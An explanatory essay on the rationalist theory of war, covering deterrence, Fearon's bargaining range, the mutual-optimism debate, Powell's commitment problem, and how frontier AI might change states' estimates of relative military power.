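# How disagreement about relative power can lead to war, and what advanced AI changes

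## How deterrence depends on judging the other side's power

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or lose more than it gained. It therefore depends on how a government considering war judges its chance of winning and its likely losses. Political scientists treat this estimate of relative power as one of the main things that decide between war and peace. Scholars have traced wars to governments not knowing how strong a rival is, to two governments holding confident estimates that contradict each other, and to governments agreeing about the present balance but expecting it to change. The spread of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into military affairs has made these judgments newly important.

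### Punishment, denial and the second strike

A defender can deter an attack in two ways, a distinction that *Beyond deterrence* (2023) credits to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Deterrence by denial makes the attack itself likely to fail, as when an army digs in along the border. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm far greater than anything the attacker could gain, even if the attack succeeds, as when a state aims missiles at its rival's cities. Most states combine the two. An attacker facing denial mainly has to judge how a battle would go, but if it also faces the threat of punishment, it has to judge whether the defender would carry it out.

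Nuclear weapons make punishment easy to threaten, but Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay for the US research institute RAND, that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after suffering an attack. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. He was disputing the view, held by many Western writers in the 1950s, that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically just by possessing the weapons. Even a large force may lack a second-strike capability, because one old bomb can destroy many modern bombers and missiles on the ground. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or dispersed.

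Wohlstetter's best illustration is his reply to the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the air force spread the bombers over ten sites and sheltered them heavily, each would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the Soviet attack. A Soviet planner who made the same calculation would have seen almost no risk of retaliation. The Defense Post (2024) concludes that the balance was not delicate, because from 1960 the United States deployed Minuteman missiles and the submarine-launched Polaris, which could survive a first strike and retaliate. This conclusion applies Wohlstetter's own test to forces the country built later.

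When both rivals have forces of this kind, neither gains much by shooting first. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* defines strategic stability as a condition in which neither side has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike in a crisis or to expand its nuclear arms. The reasoning about first strikes comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. If each side's weapons can destroy the other's, each has a reason to fire first. Each also knows that the other has the same reason, which makes waiting even more dangerous. This can turn a crisis that began over something else into a war.

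*Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) adds that a government can have an incentive to strike first or build more weapons merely because it believes its forces are vulnerable, even if they are safe. It also treats striking first and racing for arms as the same reaction on different timescales. A state that fears for its forces can use them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, or build more over several years. After two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the US east coast in August 1978, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed planes from them. Over the longer term, every nuclear-armed state has built mobile missiles or missile submarines, which are harder to destroy than weapons at fixed sites. In a joint statement of June 1990, Washington and Moscow undertook to seek agreements that would make their forces more likely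 to survive an attack and remove incentives for a first strike (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990).

### What goes into an estimate, and what stays hidden

Weapons are the easiest part of a state's power to count, but counting them leaves out a great deal. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, lists other factors: the size and quality of the armed forces, the economy behind them, the government's ability to finance a war, the quality of command, and conditions that nobody can foresee. Allies and will matter too, since a third state may join the war and a population may tire of it sooner or later than anyone expected. Biddle, in *Military Power*, argues that the way an army uses its forces does much to decide who wins, so an analyst who looks only at equipment can be badly wrong.

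In 2022, many Western experts foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine but wrongly expected a quick and decisive Russian victory. O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, calls their judgments of the two armies "wildly at variance with reality" and finds their certainty just as remarkable as the error. Pessimism about Ukraine's chances limited the military aid it received before the invasion. To explain the error, a 2022 commentary from CNAS, a Washington research centre, points to corruption and falsified reports inside the Russian forces, a war plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and exercises, and the general difficulty of predicting how troops will perform. If officers were sending false reports up the chain of command, Russia's leaders were probably misjudging their own army too.

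Governments hide some of the information an analyst needs. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) points out that states rarely publish their war plans, because an enemy who knew them would fight better. But a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long) describes the resulting trade-off, in which showing a secret capability can bring political advantage but hiding it keeps it effective in war. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can misjudge the whole balance of power. In 1956 the physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military analysis, published a careful and fairly optimistic assessment of nuclear deterrence. He thought it unlikely that the United States could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. In fact such missiles were going to carry hydrogen warheads, but this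 was still secret when he wrote. Wohlstetter used it to show that Blackett's calculations no longer held.

Ignorance does not reliably make everyone cautious. Some commentators in the 1950s were reassured by how many unknowns a nuclear war would involve. Wohlstetter replied that the defender's doubts about the attacker's missiles do not deter the attacker, who knows those missiles better and can choose when to strike.

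### The bargaining range

Fearon's article uses a short calculation to show how these estimates enter a decision to go to war. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize, such as territory, that is worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both greater than zero. These costs are measured relative to the value each state places on the prize, so a state that cares little about the territory has a high cost even if it would lose few soldiers.

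If A and B fight, A can expect p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a, or p − a, and B can expect 1 − p − b. If they settle instead, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A prefers the settlement to war if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Because both costs are positive, p − a is always smaller than p + b, and both sides prefer any split that gives A a share between those two numbers to war. This set of splits is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of war to the two states.

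If p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A settlement that gives A 0.6 leaves each side 0.1 better off than it could expect to be by fighting. The two war values add up to 0.8 because fighting would destroy the other 0.2.

Slantchev shows that even a state certain to lose can bargain. If p = 1, A expects 0.9 from war, so B may be able to keep up to 0.1 by sparing A the cost of fighting. The result also holds when a state is unhappy with the existing border. If A now holds 0.8, B would rather fight than accept its 0.2, but A would rather give up enough to satisfy B than go to war.

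War is worth p − a to A, and B can deter an attack by reducing that value through denial or punishment. Denial lowers p. If new defences cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4, war is worth 0.3 to A instead of 0.5. Punishment raises a, and a threat that raises A's expected losses from 0.1 to 0.3 has the same effect. But A decides using its own estimates of p and a. Defences that A's generals have overlooked, or a retaliatory force that they believe they can destroy, will not deter A.

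The derivation rests on three assumptions, and Fearon thinks none of them is especially demanding. First, there is one true probability p, even if the states disagree about it. Second, leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. Third, the two sides can divide the prize, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

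### Why states fight anyway

Fearon calls it the central puzzle about war that states ever fight if a better deal always exists and both governments know that war is costly. He finds that several familiar explanations do not solve it. One is that a state goes to war when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. In the example, A expects a net benefit of 0.5 from fighting, but it would do better with a settlement at 0.6. Another is that no world government exists to stop states from fighting. This explains why states can use force, but not why two of them would pass over an outcome that both prefer.

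Some sound explanations of war have little to do with judging power. Leaders may be irrational, or may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Slantchev adds that one war may look cheaper than paying indefinitely for a huge army to hold off a rival. The remaining explanations involve three kinds of problem with the balance of power itself.

**Not knowing the balance.** Suppose B has a secret that determines how strong it is. A would win a war against a weak B with probability 0.6 and against a strong B with probability 0.4. The costs of war are still 0.1 for each side. B knows its own strength, while A believes that B is weak with probability 0.75. A weak B would concede up to 0.7 to avoid war, and a strong B up to 0.5. If A demands 0.5, it is sure of peace. If it demands 0.7, it has a 75% chance of getting 0.7 and a 25% chance of a war worth 0.3 to it, for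 an average of 0.6. Because 0.6 is more than 0.5, a rational A demands 0.7 and accepts a 25% chance of war. Asking B would not help, because a weak B would also claim to be strong. Fearon shows that A can have the same incentive to gamble when both sides agree about p and A is unsure only of B's costs of war.

Two governments can hold estimates of their chances in a war that cannot both be right. Suppose they are dividing a prize worth 1. A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, B puts its own at 0.7, and war would cost each side 0.1. A will accept no less than 0.5 and B no less than 0.6, which add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both. In general, the range of acceptable deals disappears when the two estimates add up to more than 1 + a + b, where a and b are the two sides' costs of war. A smaller disagreement only narrows the range. If B had put its chance at 0.5, the range would have shrunk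 to 0.1, from 0.2 when the estimates agree. Even when the range disappears, a deal that would leave both sides better off than war still exists, because A has only one true chance of winning, but the two governments cannot identify that deal. Scholars call this kind of disagreement mutual optimism, and the historian Geoffrey Blainey built a theory of war around it.

A preventive war can happen even when neither side has private information and both agree about their relative power. Suppose both expect p, A's chance of winning a war, to fall from 0.6 now to 0.3 within ten years as B grows richer. B offers A a share of 0.6 and promises not to reduce it later. But once p has fallen, war will be worth only 0.2 to A, and B will be able to demand nearly everything above that. Both sides can foresee this. If A cares enough about the later years, it may prefer to fight now for an expected 0.5, provided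 that victory would settle the dispute permanently.

Inspections or better intelligence could help a government that does not know the balance of power, and could bring conflicting estimates closer together. They do not help a state that correctly foresees its own decline, and might even confirm its fears.

### Where advanced AI comes in

AI could change both a state's chance of winning a war and the cost of fighting it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, considers how frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, might do so. Such models may draw better conclusions from many intelligence sources at once, and even work out secrets from information that nobody thought to protect. In planning, the side whose system looks more moves ahead can set traps that its opponent does not see. AI may make cyberattacks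 cheaper, and autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a human operator, may threaten ships and aircraft that cost far more. AI may also speed up weapons research. In one of the paper's scenarios, undersea sensing advances ten times faster than before, which could expose the submarines that several states rely on for their second strike. In February 2026, the paper still treated it as an open question whether AI could make the most disruptive kinds of discovery. Since then, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and found new results in cryptography. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The paper cites Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, as saying that the military effect of AI depends less on the technology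 than on how well armed forces assimilate it. A government may therefore know what a rival's models can do and still misjudge how much they add to that rival's military strength.

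## The view that wars begin when both sides expect to do well

The historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the best-known statement of this view in *The Causes of War* (1973). Fearon quotes its central claim that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." If both governments expect to do well in a war, the least they will each accept may add up to more than there is to divide. Blainey also argued that two states are very unlikely to fight if they agree about their relative power.

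The University of California research institute IGCC (2025) describes relative power as affecting who gains more from a settlement, but not the probability of war. On this view, the danger comes when a weak state thinks it is strong, or when a state does not realize that its rival is strong.

### How far apart two estimates can be

When estimates conflict, each state works out its terms from its own figure. Let p be A's estimate of its own chance of winning a prize worth 1, q be B's estimate of A's chance, and a and b be the two sides' costs of war. A will accept no share below p − a, and B will concede no more than q + b, so a deal exists only if

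p − a ≤ q + b, which means p − q ≤ a + b.

No deal exists that both sides prefer to war when A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than their combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of what is at stake.

If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed good by fighting, A will insist on a share of at least 0.6 and B will concede no more than 0.5. No division satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 0.3 and their combined losses from war would be only 0.2. If B instead puts A's chance at 0.55, it will concede up to 0.65, and both would accept any share for A between 0.6 and 0.65. The two governments still disagree, but their estimates differ by only 0.15, which is less than their combined losses from war.

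The formula implies that the direction of the disagreement matters. If A puts its own chance at 0.4 and B puts A's chance at 0.7, both are pessimistic, and the range of acceptable deals is wider than it would be if they agreed. The formula also implies that a deal can be impossible without either side being confident of winning. If each side's losses from fighting equal only 0.02 of the prize's value, then A's estimate of 0.4 and B's estimate of 0.35 are too far apart for a deal, even though A thinks it will probably lose. When the expected losses from war are small compared with the prize, even a small disagreement can rule out a deal.

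### Why rivals do not simply compare estimates

Fearon gives three reasons why two governments might hold such different estimates. Emotion may bias leaders, as when they come to believe their own nationalist rhetoric about the courage of their soldiers. War is also so complicated that analysts with the same facts can disagree about what a new weapon or tactic will do. Finally, each government may have private information, such as a military secret or a better idea of what an ally would fight for. Blainey stressed emotion, and wrote of a "process by which nations evade reality".

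Fearon argues that only private information can explain how fully rational governments could disagree. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two rational people with the same information should give an uncertain event the same probability. But private information alone does not explain a war. A rational government knows that its rival has private information too, so it has reason to doubt its own estimate. If the two governments shared what they knew, they would reach the same estimate and could see which deals were better than fighting. Fearon therefore asks what stops them from sharing it.

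Fearon answers that even a weak state has a reason to claim strength, because each side wants good terms as well as peace. He proves that, in his model, an announcement does not change the risk of war if making it requires no sacrifice.

The same difficulty arises when a state is uncertain about its opponent's will to fight. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but a Russian government that meant to back down would have given the same one. It had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

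To be believed, B has to do something a weaker state would not want to do. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making a public commitment that would damage leaders politically at home if they broke it. Mobilising troops is convincing partly because it creates a real danger of war, and a state unwilling to fight has more reason to fear that danger. A government may therefore have to risk a war to show that it would fight one. Fearon adds that a rising state may even seek a war to prove that it is stronger than others realise.

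A state may also want its rival to take a particular strength into account but be unable to reveal that strength without making it less effective. In 1995 Fearon thought it plausible that this incentive to hide strength helped explain disagreements about power, though he noted that nobody had yet worked out the theory.

### Russia and Japan in 1904

Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War to illustrate the argument. In 1903 Russia and Japan exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which they saw as a costly diversion of resources to the wrong theatre. But they, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win, and they refused to make any real concession. They expected Japan, as the weaker power, to settle for less. On 4 February 1904 the Japanese imperial council decided to go to war. The chief of staff told the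 council that Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately.

The two sides' estimates of their own chances therefore added up to well over one. If the Russians put theirs at 0.9, the total exceeded one by 0.4. A settlement could then have satisfied both governments only if they expected their combined losses from fighting to equal at least 40% of the disputed territory's value.

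Much of the disagreement arose because Japan knew things that Russia did not. Japan's far superior intelligence service had given its army a clear understanding of Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region. Japanese leaders also knew how much a decade of reform, training and investment had improved their own largely untested forces. Britain, Japan's new ally, was the only European power with a better idea of this improvement.

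Almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. Russia might have compromised if it had known how strong Japan was, but Tokyo had no good way to show it. The Russians would have had no reason to believe an announcement that Japan's army was good. Explaining how Japan planned to win would have been more convincing, but it might also have ruined the plan. Japan attacked, and won the war the following year.

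The case fits mutual optimism well, with two qualifications. The Russians also believed that Japan would not dare to attack them, so they misjudged Japan's will as well as its strength. The chief of staff gave Japan even odds only if it attacked immediately, so Tokyo had a reason to hurry whether or not Russia was overconfident.

### When only one side is unsure

In 1904 Japan understood the balance of power much better than Russia did. Uncertainty on one side can be enough to cause a war, because one state, A, may gamble that its rival, B, is weak. How confident A must be to take that gamble depends on the odds of winning and the losses from fighting. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins.

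A demand of 0.5 is safe. A demand of 0.8 satisfies only a weak B, and war against a strong B is worth just 0.3 to A. Let r be the probability, in A's judgment, that B is weak. The larger demand then brings A an average of

0.8r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.5r,

which is more than 0.5 whenever r is greater than 0.4. If A thinks the two types equally likely, it expects 0.55 from the larger demand and knowingly accepts an even chance of war.

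Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. Slantchev and Tarar give the general rule in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. If d is the difference between A's chances against the two types, here 0.3, A makes the risky demand when it thinks the probability that B is strong is below d ÷ (d + a + b), here 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Costlier wars make A more cautious. If war cost each side 0.3 instead of 0.1, the threshold would fall to one third, and A would make the risky demand only if it thought B was more than twice as likely to be weak as strong.

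Fearon rejects Blainey's claim that states hardly ever fight when they agree about their relative power. He argues that A may also risk war when it is unsure only about B's costs of war.

### What a rival's willingness to fight reveals

Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational governments. They begin with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own number, and say whether they want to play. If both agree, each pays a fee of less than one sixth, and the player with the higher number wins 1 while the other loses 1. If they tie, they pay only the fee. If either declines, neither wins or pays anything.

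With a 4, Alice beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two, so on average she gains one sixth before the fee. By the same calculation, she should also play with a 5 or a 6, but not with a 3 or lower. But Bob will reason the same way and play only if he has at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then at best tie, so she should decline with a 4, and so should Bob. Now each will face only a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie too, and both should decline with it. That leaves only a 6, which can only tie with another 6 and lose the fee, so neither should agree to play, whatever they roll.

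Fey and Ramsay extend this reasoning to states, with private reports on troops or allies in place of the dice. They make four main assumptions:

- The two governments start from the same belief about how likely each possible situation is, and differ only because they later receive different private information.
- War happens only if both stand firm. Either can choose a settlement instead, whatever the other does.
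- The terms of the settlement may depend on the true balance of power, but not on which side chose to settle.
- When a war is about to happen, both sides know it.

The proof starts with all the situations in which both governments would stand firm. Because both know that war is coming, both know that they are in one of these situations. A will stand firm only if its average chance of winning across them is at least its average share of the settlement plus its cost of war, and the same goes for B. The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares of the settlement, so adding the two conditions together requires 1 to be at least as large as 1 plus the total cost of war, which is impossible.

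A government that sees its rival ready to fight should conclude that it has underestimated the rival or overestimated itself. Fey and Ramsay compare this to two capitals connected by a hot line. If both governments know that they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept. The result still holds if governments reason imperfectly by ignoring unpleasant news or by failing to draw a conclusion when an expected report does not arrive.

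### The power to impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar reply that this result comes from the rule that either side can stop a war by choosing to settle. In their example, two states have an even chance of winning and war costs of 0.25 each, so war is worth 0.25 to both. A settlement would give the first state 0.8 and the second 0.2. The second would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules the first can choose the settlement and the second must accept it. War is impossible here even though neither side has private information, so we can't infer anything about optimism from the absence of war.

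Slantchev and Tarar find the same problem with the hot line. In their version, a state that is content with the existing border can reopen talks every time its dissatisfied rival decides to fight. The rival cannot attack without the contented state's consent, so that state never has to concede anything and the border never moves. They call this result "obviously substantively silly".

Slantchev and Tarar prefer the model behind the risk-return trade-off, in which one state makes a single offer and a rejection means war. Either state can still prevent war, but only on terms that the other accepts. The first can offer enough to satisfy even a strong rival, and the second can accept whatever it is offered. Slantchev and Tarar call the first state optimistic if it is confident enough that its rival is weak to risk an offer that a strong rival would reject. They call the second optimistic if it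 is strong. Under these definitions, war occurs if and only if both states are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay had already objected that, in models of this kind, once a strong rival has rejected the offer, the first state knows the rival is strong and would rather offer more. The first state is no longer optimistic when the war begins, and fights only because the model doesn't allow a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this is true only if there are just two types of rival. Suppose the rival's chance of winning could be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, war costs each side 0.1, and the first state gives the strongest type a probability of 0.3 and the middle type one third. Its best first offer satisfies only the weakest type. A rejection raises the probability of the strongest type to about 0.47, which is still too low to justify an offer that type would accept. If the first state could make a second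 offer, it would offer enough to satisfy the middle type and risk war again.

Slantchev and Tarar also think that the dice game is a poor guide to a crisis. A player with a 6 wants the other to play and wants to hide the number, so agreeing to play is evidence of a high number. A strong state in a crisis wants its rival to know that it is strong, because the rival may then concede. A weak state wants to seem strong for the same reason. So a rival learns much less when a state stands firm than Alice learns when Bob agrees to play.

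### When either side can attack

Fey and Ramsay accepted part of this criticism. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011), they described their original setting as a thought experiment and turned to models in which either state can start a war alone. They compared these wars to the light in an office shared by two students. If the light is sometimes on when only one student is there, the presence of both cannot explain it. Similarly, one optimistic state may be enough to start a war.

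Their most developed example, in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019), involves a new, unproven military technology, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each of two states is equally likely to have the means to attack with it, a defence against it, or neither. A state with the offensive weapon wins nine times in ten against a state with neither, but only three times in ten against a state with the defence. All other pairings are even. Peace gives each state a payoff of 0.5, and fighting might reduce each state's payoff by 0.05.

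A state with the weapon and a state with the defence each have a 57% chance of winning, averaged over all possible rivals, so war looks slightly better than peace to both. But a state's decision makes a difference only if its rival is not going to attack anyway. States with the offensive weapon attack, so a state with the defence should consider only its chances against rivals without the weapon. Those chances are even, which is too low to justify a war, so it chooses peace. Two states with the defence therefore do not fight, even though both are optimistic. War does begin when a state with the weapon meets one with neither, although only the attacker is optimistic.

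Fey and Ramsay also find that better information for one side can cause a war. Suppose two states both have the defence, and one learns exactly what its rival has. The rival knows this. The informed state will now attack only when the odds favour it, which they never do against a state with the defence. It therefore holds back whether or not it has the weapon, and the rival can no longer infer from this restraint that it lacks the weapon. The rival's estimate of its own chance of winning goes back to 57%, and it attacks.

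In a second example, two pessimistic states can fight. Each has a one-in-three chance of having a hidden vulnerability, and a state without one is sound. A sound state wins 65% of its wars against a vulnerable one, every other pairing is even, and war costs each side 0.1. On average, a sound state has a 55% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.45 to it and peace 0.5. Peace is one possible outcome. But if a sound state expects other sound states to attack, its own decision matters only against a vulnerable rival, since a sound rival will fight it anyway. War against a vulnerable rival is worth 0.55, so sound states attack, and war breaks out unless both states are vulnerable, which gives it a probability of 8/9.

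*Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2016) argues that Slantchev and Tarar's model links optimism to war almost by definition, because it counts the first state as optimistic exactly when that state is ready to risk war. The link no longer holds if the second side also lacks a tiny amount of information. Fey and Ramsay try other definitions of mutual optimism, including estimates that add up to more than one, and find none that is both necessary and sufficient for war. A state that is almost certain to lose may still make a risky demand to show that it is a little stronger than it might have been.

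They also point out that once A is confident enough to gamble, more confidence makes war less likely. In the example with demands of 0.5 and 0.8, the risk of war is nearly 60% when A thinks the chance that B is weak is just over 40%, but only 10% when A thinks it is 90%. This is because the model assumes that A's beliefs are right on average, so when A is confident that B is weak, B usually is. The calculation does not cover the governments Blainey was concerned with, whose confidence has no such basis.

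The models differ mainly in who can start a war and who can stop one.

| Model | How a war starts | How a state can prevent it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fey and Ramsay, 2007 | Both states stand firm | Either can choose a settlement on terms it cannot influence | Mutual optimism never causes war |
| Slantchev and Tarar | One state makes an offer and the other rejects it | The first can offer more, or the second can accept | War occurs only when both are optimistic, as they define it |
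| Fey and Ramsay, 2016 | The same, but both states have private information | The same | No definition of mutual optimism is both necessary and sufficient for war |
| Fey and Ramsay, 2019 | Either state attacks | Neither can prevent it alone | Mutual optimism is never necessary for war and sometimes not sufficient |

In most real crises one state can attack without the other's consent, so the 2007 theorem describes few of them directly. But it shows that differing estimates are not enough to explain a war between rational governments, and that an explanation must also account for why neither government learned from the other's behaviour. In the other three models, uncertainty about power can lead to war, and the dispute is mostly about whether "mutual optimism" is the right name for the cause. Finding out how often real wars begin this way requires statistical tests.

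### Starting from different beliefs

The dice game also depends on Alice and Bob agreeing about how dice behave. If Alice were sure the dice favoured her, and Bob equally sure they favoured him, both might play. Each would think the other was willing to play because of a mistake. In economics, a prior is the belief someone holds before receiving any private information. Most models of war assume that the two sides have the same prior.

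Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, dropped this assumption. In their model, two nations have different prior beliefs about which of them would win a war fought to the end, and they bargain while they fight. They model the war as a random walk, in which chance moves the advantage back and forth. Smith and Stam find that later disputes are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one. If another war does break out, it tends to be shorter when the previous one was long and costly. This may be because battles give both sides the same evidence, and a long war gives them more of it.

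Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that differing priors explain too little. If education, culture and experience account for the difference, it is a difference in information, which a model with a common prior can include. If nothing accounts for it, they argue, the theory nearly amounts to the claim that nations fight because they like to.

They also show that rational states with a common prior can draw different conclusions from the same news. Suppose there are six equally likely scenarios, A would win the war only in the first two, and the second is the true one. A's intelligence has narrowed the possibilities to scenarios 2, 5 and 6, and B's has narrowed them to 2, 3 and 5, so both put A's chance of winning at one third. Both then learn that scenario 3 is false. A had already ruled it out and keeps its estimate, but B is left with 2 and 5 and raises its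 estimate to one half, so the two now disagree. Such a disagreement cannot last once the two estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each side knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

In *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, Smith and Stam (2006) defended their approach as a useful way to study how rational opponents who disagree might settle their differences during a war. Fey and Ramsay (2007) give them some support, conceding that different priors may make war possible even under rules that would otherwise prevent it. They also prove that a model of rational states with different priors is mathematically equivalent to one in which states share a prior but process information badly. The second description is close to what Blainey meant by nations evading reality.

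How strong the 2007 objection is therefore depends partly on whether two governments in a crisis start from the same belief. They are more likely to if both armies have recently fought with familiar weapons and each side has studied the results. Before a new weapon is first used in war, there are no such results to study, and the two governments may have little more than their own theories of how it will perform.

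## The view that a coming shift in power is the greater danger

Two governments can agree about who would win a war today and still fight because they also agree that this will soon change. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general version of this argument. He accepts that governments misjudge one another and that private information explains important parts of many wars. But he thinks theorists who concentrated on private information overlooked wars that better information would not have prevented.

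### Wars that better information would not have prevented

Most models of private information start from a situation in which fully informed states would never fight. Powell points out that this implies that once a state content with the existing border knows what its dissatisfied rival would settle for, it should always prefer to concede that much rather than fight, however large the concession.

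The 1930s do not fit this pattern well. What Britain learned about Hitler's aims made war more likely, whereas it would have led to a deal if uncertainty had been the whole problem. British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became increasingly sure that it faced a rival it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could not "see any way of accommodating" Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

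Powell accepts that the events of 1939 can be read as a German misjudgment, since Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia and Germany might have expected it to do so again over Poland. But he finds it much harder to attribute Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 to doubts about whether Britain would stand firm.

Long civil wars raise a similar difficulty. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength, tactics and resolve, so ignorance can hardly be what keeps them fighting. This difficulty applies mainly to civil wars, because wars between states are usually much shorter. Only six of the 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted five years or more.

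Neither example proves that a shift in power caused the fighting, but both suggest that something other than ignorance can cause fighting. Powell's main candidate is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would accept today fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it after becoming stronger.

### A promise that would not be kept

Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide now and another worth 1 later. A war now would decide who gets both. A would win with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is therefore worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A and 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B. Both would prefer to split each prize 0.7 to 0.3, which would give A 1.4 and B 0.6.

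Now suppose both governments know that A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 by the second period. A war over the second prize would then be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to A, and B would have no reason to offer more. Even if B gives up the whole first prize, peace is worth only 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to A. War now is worth 1.3, so A attacks. B would gladly promise A 0.4 of the second prize, which would leave A with 1.4 and B with 0.6, but A knows that B will be able to break this promise without penalty.

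If A's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, war in the second period is still worth 0.4 to A, and B will have to offer at least that much. Peace can then be worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to A, and the two can avoid a war. With these numbers, B can offer enough now to keep the peace if A expects its later chance of winning to be higher than 0.4.

The example assumes that B will dictate the terms in the second period. If A could still set the terms despite its weakness, it could give B only the 0.7 that war would then be worth to B, and keep 0.3 for itself. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to A, the same as war, and A would be sure to attack only if its chance of winning were going to fall below 0.2. Skilful bargaining can therefore make up for some decline in power, but not for a steep one.

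### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell's general rule is that states fight when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. The surplus is what remains of the prize after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting. In his model of preventive war, the two states divide a prize in every period without end, and a war destroys a fraction d of its value. Let D be the rise in the growing state's chance of winning. If the states care enough about the future, they fight when

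D × (1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy 20% of the value at stake, a shift in power of more than 0.25 leads to war. If it would destroy only 10%, a shift of just over 0.11 is enough. In this model the declining state makes the offers, so it gets the best terms it can hold its rival to. When the shift is above the threshold, even those terms are worse for the declining state than war.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. When war destroys 20% of the value, a single shift of 0.5 meets the condition, but five shifts of 0.1, one in each period, do not. At each smaller step, the declining state loses less by waiting than by fighting, so its rival can compensate it for waiting.

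Powell finds that the same mechanism explains preemptive attacks, in which a state strikes because it believes its rival is about to. Suppose that a state's chance of winning is p + f if it strikes first and p − f if its rival does. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which would reduce its own chance of winning by 2f. This shift could happen overnight, whereas the shift that leads to a preventive war may take years. If war destroys 20% of the value, no division is safe from attack once 2f exceeds 0.25, the same threshold as before.

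Concessions can also shift power when the disputed territory is itself a source of military strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the Six Day War of 1967. Fearon had shown in 1996 that a state will keep making small concessions, even though they weaken it and invite further demands, as long as each one changes the balance only slightly. War becomes a danger when the next piece of land includes something like a mountain pass, which would change the balance suddenly. In Powell's version, the change must again be at least 0.25 for war to become a danger if war destroys 20% of the value.

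A shift of power inside a country can have the same effect. Suppose the faction in office has an even chance of staying there if it makes peace, but a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Whichever faction holds office keeps 90% of what the country gains and gives the other faction 10%. The country would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would destroy 10% of the prize. If the foreign rival surrendered the whole prize peacefully, the faction in office could expect to get 50% of it. It can expect the equivalent of about 52% of the prize from fighting, so no foreign concession can persuade it to make peace. To prevent war, the opposition would have to promise to share more generously if it took office, and it can't commit to that.

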